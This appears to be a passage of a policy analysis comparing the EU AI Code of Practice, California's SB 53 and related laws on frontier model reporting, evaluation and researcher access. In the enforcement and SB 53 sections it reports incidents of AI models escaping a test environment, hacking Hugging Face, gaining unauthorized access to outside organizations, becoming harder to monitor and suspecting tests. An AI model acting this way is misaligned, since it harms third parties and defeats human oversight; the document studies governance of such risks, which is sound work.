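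Under one of two exemptions, a developer can go without outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Code also suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so a company with no evaluator in mind would probably need to start looking about eight weeks before release.

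The other exemption is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model" and has to establish three things for the risk in question:

- It doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the specific dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
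- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, where a second full round of outside tests would add little. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because developers release flagships to raise the scores.

The choice of reference model is more questionable. It can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know the older model well and have no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable, but the model need not have been assessed under the Code.

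The comparison also depends on the developer's own tests. A company that put little effort into elicitation would get lower scores for its new model, and might then avoid the outside tests that could have exposed the problem. An outdated benchmark could have the same effect, as when an easy virology test failed to show o3's improvement over o1. The Code requires up-to-date benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which are meant to prevent such mistakes, and the developer must justify the comparison in its Model Report.

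The AI Office should examine these justifications closely, because "similarly safe or safer" status removes several duties at once. The developer can skip outside evaluation and need not give outside evaluators free access after release, send six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. A single comparison by the developer could therefore reduce scrutiny by the regulator, independent experts and the public.

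### The dispute during drafting

Reporting and outside evaluation were among the most contested parts of the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper with no named author, presents the industry's case. It was sent to Germany's economy ministry in February 2025, and the German parliament's lobby register, in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), identifies the sender as Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland.

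The second draft would have required companies to report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. Microsoft argued that a fixed schedule would not reflect the level of risk and would take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. It wanted updates only when a model's risks had changed substantially.

Microsoft also objected to giving outside evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models. It said the normal practice is to give selected testers access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It argued that the Code should also recognize outside research after release, responsible disclosure (privately reporting a flaw before publishing it) and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

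Other companies had similar complaints. Twelve industry associations called the third draft a step in the right direction in an open letter but still found its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology firms of lobbying to weaken the Code and of having had structural advantages from early in the process.

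Soder and Oueslati (2025), of the European think tank interface, argued for outside testing in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They compared internal testing to students writing and grading their own exams, and said the problem is especially serious for AI because testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers. It requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms too, even though the platforms hold sensitive technology and their auditors are also new to the work.

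Their economic argument was that small European firms build products on other companies' models and have too little bargaining power to demand proof that the models are safe. A car manufacturer can insist on certificates from its suppliers, but a startup usually has to accept a large AI company's terms. If the developer paid for one credible assessment, thousands of customers would not each have to investigate the model.

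The comparison with boilers is limited because inspectors know what a safe boiler is and have settled ways to test one, while nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. A clean result from an outside evaluator could therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. Internal tests have the same weakness, and a developer has a stronger motive to overlook it. Microsoft's alternatives would mostly come after release, too late to affect the decision to release. Bug bounty hunters would also usually lack the helpful-only version they would need to measure dangerous abilities.

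The final Code gave both sides something they wanted. Companies now reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them. The six-month schedule now applies only to Model Reports on the most capable models, with the exceptions described above. Evaluators must get "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access, and may have to sign confidentiality agreements. Soder and Oueslati had asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The Code sets the same search period, stated as 20 business days, but also exempts similarly safe models, which they had not proposed. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the Code lets the developer judge whether an evaluator meets the qualifications.

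### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. For the public, Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but need not include individual scores.

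For the invented virology test, the two readers might get the following:

| | AI Office | Public, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 41 of 100 correct, with 30 refusals counted as wrong, and separate results for a helpful-only version | "The model performed below expert level in virology" |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and number of attempts | Nothing |
| Sample answers | At least five random questions and answers | Nothing |
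| Human baseline | The scores of the six virologists and the conditions they worked under | Nothing |
| Judgment of risk | Detailed reasons, the safety margin and what would undermine them | "We consider the risk acceptable" |
| Safeguards | Every safety measure and its limitations | A general description |

The sentence about virology would be accurate but misleading. An official could see that the refusals had lowered the score, but a journalist or a customer could not.

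Some developers publish much more than Measure 10.2 requires. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, is far more detailed and could probably serve as the summary. But the extra detail is voluntary, so Anthropic could publish a much less detailed document next time without breaking the Code. It could also publish nothing if it had good grounds for arguing that a summary wasn't necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

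The public may learn more from outside evaluators. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe or safer. These evaluators can publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release also control the publication of their reports, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

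### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask companies for information and discuss their practices with them, but it couldn't punish them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how to improve the developers' practices.

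The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Her statement is consistent with 24 August and rules out 29 August, a date that also circulates.

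A Commission spokesman told the news service MLex (Borak, 2026) that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Most probably did not get detailed questions about catastrophic risks. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen explained that officials had already been in close contact with others.

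The Commission's safety questions covered several subjects that belong in a Model Report: how much access developers gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, how they protected their models from theft and how they monitored use after release. A company that ignores a first request can get a second, and can then be fined for not answering. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing to provide information can by itself lead to a fine. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

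Virkkunen did not name the companies in August. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

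Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office received a full report on it. Developers must, however, report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused. Officials might therefore first learn about an internal model's dangers from an incident report, after the model had caused harm.

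By late November, the Commission had sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

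### How far results can be compared and checked

The AI Office can compare developers better than anyone outside the companies could before, because it receives reports on the same four risks with the same kinds of information about scoring and elicitation. It can at least tell when a comparison would be unfair. However, the Code doesn't set common tests, so one company could comply by measuring hacking ability with simulated company networks and another by using short puzzles. Each company also sets its own risk tiers, so two companies could call a risk "acceptable" and mean different things.

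The AI Office could solve much of this problem by using its power to evaluate models. If it ran the same hidden tests on every signatory's model, with similar elicitation effort, it would get most of the benefits of a shared suite without needing the companies' consent. In the requests known so far, it has asked companies for information, which is a much weaker basis for comparison.

The changelog and regular updates should help officials who compare one company's models over time notice when a test or method has changed. Developers do not have to run old models on new tests, so officials may still have to request those results separately.

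The AI Office can also check a result by reading samples, asking for the full records, comparing them with an outside evaluator's report and testing the model itself. Doing this for several companies at once takes skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, following the UK's AI Security Institute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the Swiss think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

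In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other civil-society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems right, because until officials regularly rerun tests or inspect full records, they will have to take the developer's word for much of a Model Report, although the report is more detailed than a system card and lying in it is riskier.

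The Code lets the public compare very little, because two summaries could satisfy Measure 10.2 without a single score in common. People also can't check the summaries against the full Model Reports, which the AI Office must treat as confidential. They have some indirect assurance because a regulator could discover a false statement, but they generally won't know whether it has looked. For actual figures, they still depend on independent evaluators, on what developers choose to put in their system cards and, in the US, on state laws such as California's SB 53.

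## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California's law is aimed more at the public than the EU's Code, under which developers send the detailed safety document to a regulator. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the largest ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 is only a state law, but 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based in California (Fortune, 2025).

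### What developers must publish

A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The text of the statute, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them different duties:

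| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Its website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework |
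| Safety framework | Nothing | Publish it, follow it, review it every year, and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Nothing |
| Risks from internal use | Nothing | Send the state summaries of any assessments, by default every three months |

A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to publish anything about safety tests. A large developer can put the required summaries in its system card, which then counts as its transparency report.

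SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must assess.

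### No required tests, and no audit

In the law's opening findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties that follow standardize only the subjects a report must cover. They don't specify a test, metric or format, or address elicitation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers simply have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

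Two large developers could comply without publishing any comparable figures. One might summarize a biology uplift study while the other summarizes a private set of multiple-choice questions, and both could conclude that the risk is low. A developer that used no outside evaluators could meet the requirement to describe their involvement by reporting that it used none.

Earlier proposals would have required more of developers. According to Lawfare, SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have made third-party audits compulsory and held developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis for SB 53. SB 53 also required audits at first, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to satisfy opponents. The committee's analysis lists other concessions: lawmakers cut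 the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and made some incidents reportable only if they caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 gives readers one new reason to believe what a developer publishes, because it bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it might apply to a company that summarized seven good results and left out three bad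 ones.

The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that made an honest mistake, but it could also protect one that put too little effort into elicitation and sincerely believed the resulting low score. To win a case, the state might have to show that competent testers would have known the score was too low, which would be difficult without agreed testing standards.

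Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send it to any official. Readers can see from the description that something was removed, but they would not learn of a test that a summary never mentioned, because leaving it out requires no redaction.

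Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act. Fortune reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law a step forward but considered the penalties relatively weak and wanted "actual transparency" in reporting.

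### Models used only inside the company

California requires more reporting on internal use than the EU Code, whose Model Report is due only at release. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. These are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

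SB 53 keeps developers' summaries of their internal-model assessments confidential and exempts them from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments. The Office receives only the summaries and has no power under SB 53 to demand the full assessments or test the models. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the law does not require a similar report on internal use.

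This still seems worth having. If a company assessed an internal model in March and released it in September, the Office would have a dated record of what the company believed six months earlier. Officials could compare it with the transparency report and ask about any discrepancy.

### Models below the 10^26 threshold

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage does alone. A developer that makes a new model by training an old one further must also count the computing power used to train the old one.

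Even with this broad count, the law may not cover some of the most capable models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. If Kaplan's figures include every stage that the statute counts, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without a transparency report. But some of those models might be over the threshold if the figures leave out a later stage, or the training of an earlier model that a new one was built on.

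Anthropic would probably remain a frontier developer in either case, because training one model above the threshold is enough, and "most" suggests that it has trained at least one. But the main duties apply only to frontier models. For a model below the threshold, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report, and the law only encourages it to report incidents. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover such a model either. The whistleblower protections, however, cover risks from foundation models of any size.

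The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest rules but need no transparency report in California. Anthropic publishes long system cards anyway, but a less open company with equally efficient methods could publish nothing.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers. Developers don't have to state in the transparency report how much computing power they used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A missing report could therefore mean that a company broke the law or that the model was exempt.

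By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, considering whether people outside a company can verify which models are covered. Only the Legislature can change them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation. Even the Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, says the law's value depends partly on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, so a fixed computing threshold will probably miss more of the strongest models each year. A test of ability could supplement the threshold, but developers would have to agree on the test.

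### The complaint against OpenAI

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so outsiders can compare that framework with the results the developer publishes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made this comparison in September 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

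In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four risks and giving it a tier from one to three for each. The risks were hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards included any of these tiers.

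OpenAI responded that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

This answer is plausible for hacking, because the card contains an assessment, though on a different scale. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI carried out the loss-of-control assessment it had promised, the law required it to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI might argue that its framework allows the older evaluations to stand in for the new tiers, and only a case brought by the Attorney General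 could settle that. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

The complaint shows the kind of checking that SB 53 makes possible. The Midas Project needed only public documents to notice that an assessment appeared to be missing, but it could not have used them to find out whether the "critical" rating was right. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that companies choose the rules they must follow, so a developer could avoid this kind of complaint by promising less.

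### The hack that nobody had to report

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which involved two models it was testing internally. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model and theft or alteration of its parameters count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

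Signatories of the EU Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused. California's rule is narrower, partly because lawmakers changed the bill to win over opponents. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed California's SB 53, asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

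The amendment would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, and officials would learn of similar cases without relying on companies to volunteer the information. But it is narrow. It would not necessarily cover a model sabotaging its developer's safety research, and it would not require developers to publish more of their test results.

### Quiet changes to the frameworks

A large developer can rewrite its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much readers learn from developers' explanations of such changes.

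Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through these developers' twelve revisions and recorded whether each one became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same, and which commitments were new. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the commitment's scope, how binding it was or what would trigger it. Zhu then assessed whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

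xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 64% of them, the developer's account did not fully identify the change. That figure includes 30% that the account did not mention at all and 34% where it named only the general subject.

| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
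| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Developers' accounts of their changes failed to fully identify 70% of weakened, removed or relocated commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this among the twelve items in its list of changes.

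Such changes make a developer's results harder to compare over time. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". If Google reported under each version that a model was below the threshold, readers could not assume the two statements meant the same thing.

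Across all twelve revisions, Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced a change, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Still, they put the share of changes in that sample that were not fully identified at 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The overall figure also falls from 64% to 49% when counted by framework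 section instead of by commitment.

Of the eight revisions published with a written account, five came after SB 53 took effect. The accounts did not fully identify 67% of the changes in those five, compared with 60% in the earlier three. These are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign that it helped. Zhu's explanation is that a justification tells readers why a framework changed without necessarily listing what changed, so Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would also work. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for its largest. When Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it missed two. A redline takes a developer almost no effort to produce, so California could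 require one immediately.

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in late 2025. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on New York's and California's, according to KPMG (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California does not require outside audits, so the three laws do not share that requirement.

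The similarity should make it easier for a company to use much the same framework and reports in all three states. But it does little to help someone compare two companies, as long as each company sets its own thresholds and tests in its framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. KPMG suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge some of them.

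### Trust, verification and the proposed amendments

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. The report also argues that the law isn't sufficient and that California should build up its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

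The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. People with a stake in the law's success helped make the case for it, though this does not make their argument wrong.

There is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test models. Whistleblowers may be the best check on a false summary, because the employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents are often the people who would know that a published summary left out a bad result. SB 53 protects these employees if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous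 way to raise concerns internally. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the final one does not.

Others object that the law is too burdensome. The committee's analysis lists two industry groups that opposed the bill outright and three that opposed it unless amended. CSIS reports that the federal government has fought state regulation because it worries about slowing AI development. This objection seems weak for the reporting duties, because the leading developers already published frameworks and system cards, and a card with the required summaries satisfies the law. The American Enterprise Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The objection is stronger against conflicting rules from several states.

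California is now considering stricter requirements. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up a system for certifying independent verification organizations and regulating AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then asked officials to study whether verification organizations should have to verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and to consider making more loss-of-control incidents reportable. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the officials went further in November, recommending that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.

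None of this was law in early December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another executive order so that state agencies could start preparing. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also supports firm standards and independent verification. If verifiers only confirmed that each company ran its own tests honestly, readers could trust the results more but still couldn't compare them across companies. To make results comparable, the state would have to require some tests that every large developer runs in the same way.

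## Giving vetted researchers access to checkpoints

Even if California required every developer to run the same tests, a low failure rate wouldn't show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it. To find out, outsiders need versions that developers usually keep private, such as helpful-only models and checkpoints from earlier in training. Several proposals would let selected researchers test these versions, usually on the developer's own servers so that nobody can copy the model.

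### What each level of access can answer

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use AI systems without releasing the systems for anyone to copy. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applied the idea to safety research, drawing on published papers and interviews with researchers about what access they needed. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of which value belongs to which variable. The best open models couldn't do this reliably, and the researcher had too little access to the closed models that could.

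Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs", interfaces that would let trusted researchers do more with a model than ordinary customers can. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued for going further. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's internal computations and train it further. Developers could offer several levels in between:

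| Access | What the researcher gets | A safety question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A model that stays the same and has a permanent ID | Can someone else repeat the reported result? |
| Output probabilities | The chance the model gave to each possible next word | How likely is an answer that rarely appears in samples? |
| Hidden reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers | Did the model fail, refuse or suspect a test? |
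| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model on new examples | How easily could someone undo the safety training? |
| Helpful-only and base models | Versions without training to refuse, or with only the initial training on text | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies from earlier points in training | When did a dangerous ability or bad habit appear? |
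| Full weights and internals | The model's parameters and internal activity | Does the model have knowledge or tendencies that prompts don't bring out? |

The most basic requirement is that researchers have access to a fixed version of the model. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that a developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. An arbitrary ID for each version would let researchers identify the version they tested without revealing how the developer built it. They would still have to trust the developer to assign the IDs honestly.

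Output probabilities make some tests much more efficient. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 30% of the time. A researcher who asks ten times can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With output probabilities, a single request shows the 30% directly. The gain is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which varies between runs.

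Hidden reasoning can show why a model got a low score. In the simulated hacking exercises described earlier, for example, the written reasoning of newer Claude models often included suspicions that they were being tested. Fine-tuning lets researchers test whether a model that now refuses every harmful request would still do so after an attacker retrained it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

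Intermediate checkpoints would help researchers trace a problem to its source. If a finished model deceives its users, researchers could test earlier copies to see whether the behavior came from the initial training on text or from a later stage. Bucknall and Trager included intermediate checkpoints in their list of possible kinds of access but not among their five core recommendations. They prioritized "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or in how the developer fine-tuned them.

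Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A tester who can only prompt the model can collect many conversations in which it doesn't pander, but it might still pander in the next one. A tester with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity indicates whether the user is conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

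The methods for this kind of test were immature when Bucknall and Trager did their interviews, and one researcher thought none could yet support confident claims about safety. White-box testing has since proved useful mainly on open models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

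*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access works whatever the model's design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces results that match how the system would behave in practice. This is a good argument for using black-box tests to measure how often the public model answers harmful requests. But black-box access to the public model can't show how much harm the model could do once somebody got past its safeguards.

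Developers that publish their models' weights already give researchers most of this access. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published the weights of its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that open models let many people work on safety, but also warns that the risks of misuse are real and that a company can't reverse a release. For closed models, researchers need the developer's permission.

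### What two falling scores can hide

Suppose a developer releases one model in spring and another in autumn, and a researcher sends both the same harmful requests. The first gives a harmful answer to 6% of them and the second to 3%. The researcher then repeats the test on the helpful-only versions.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 6% | 3% |
| Helpful-only version | 40% | 70% |
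| Share of failures that safety training removed | 85% | about 96% |

The last row comes from (40 − 6) / 40 and (70 − 3) / 70. The developer's safety training has improved, but the underlying model has become much more willing or able to help with harmful requests.

Readers couldn't learn this from the released scores. If the second helpful-only model had failed 20% of the time instead of 70%, the released version could still have failed 3% of the time. Safety training would then have removed 85% of failures, the same share as before, and the whole improvement would have come from a less dangerous underlying model.

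Which model is safer depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards. Suppose they succeed on a share *s* of requests, chosen at random, and that the model then behaves like its helpful-only version. The failure rates would be:

- First model: 6% × (1 − *s*) + 40% × *s*
- Second model: 3% × (1 − *s*) + 70% × *s*

The two rates are equal when *s* is 1/11, or about 9%, so the second model is safer only when *s* is below that. If attackers got past the safeguards on 20% of requests, the first model would fail about 13% of the time and the second about 16%.

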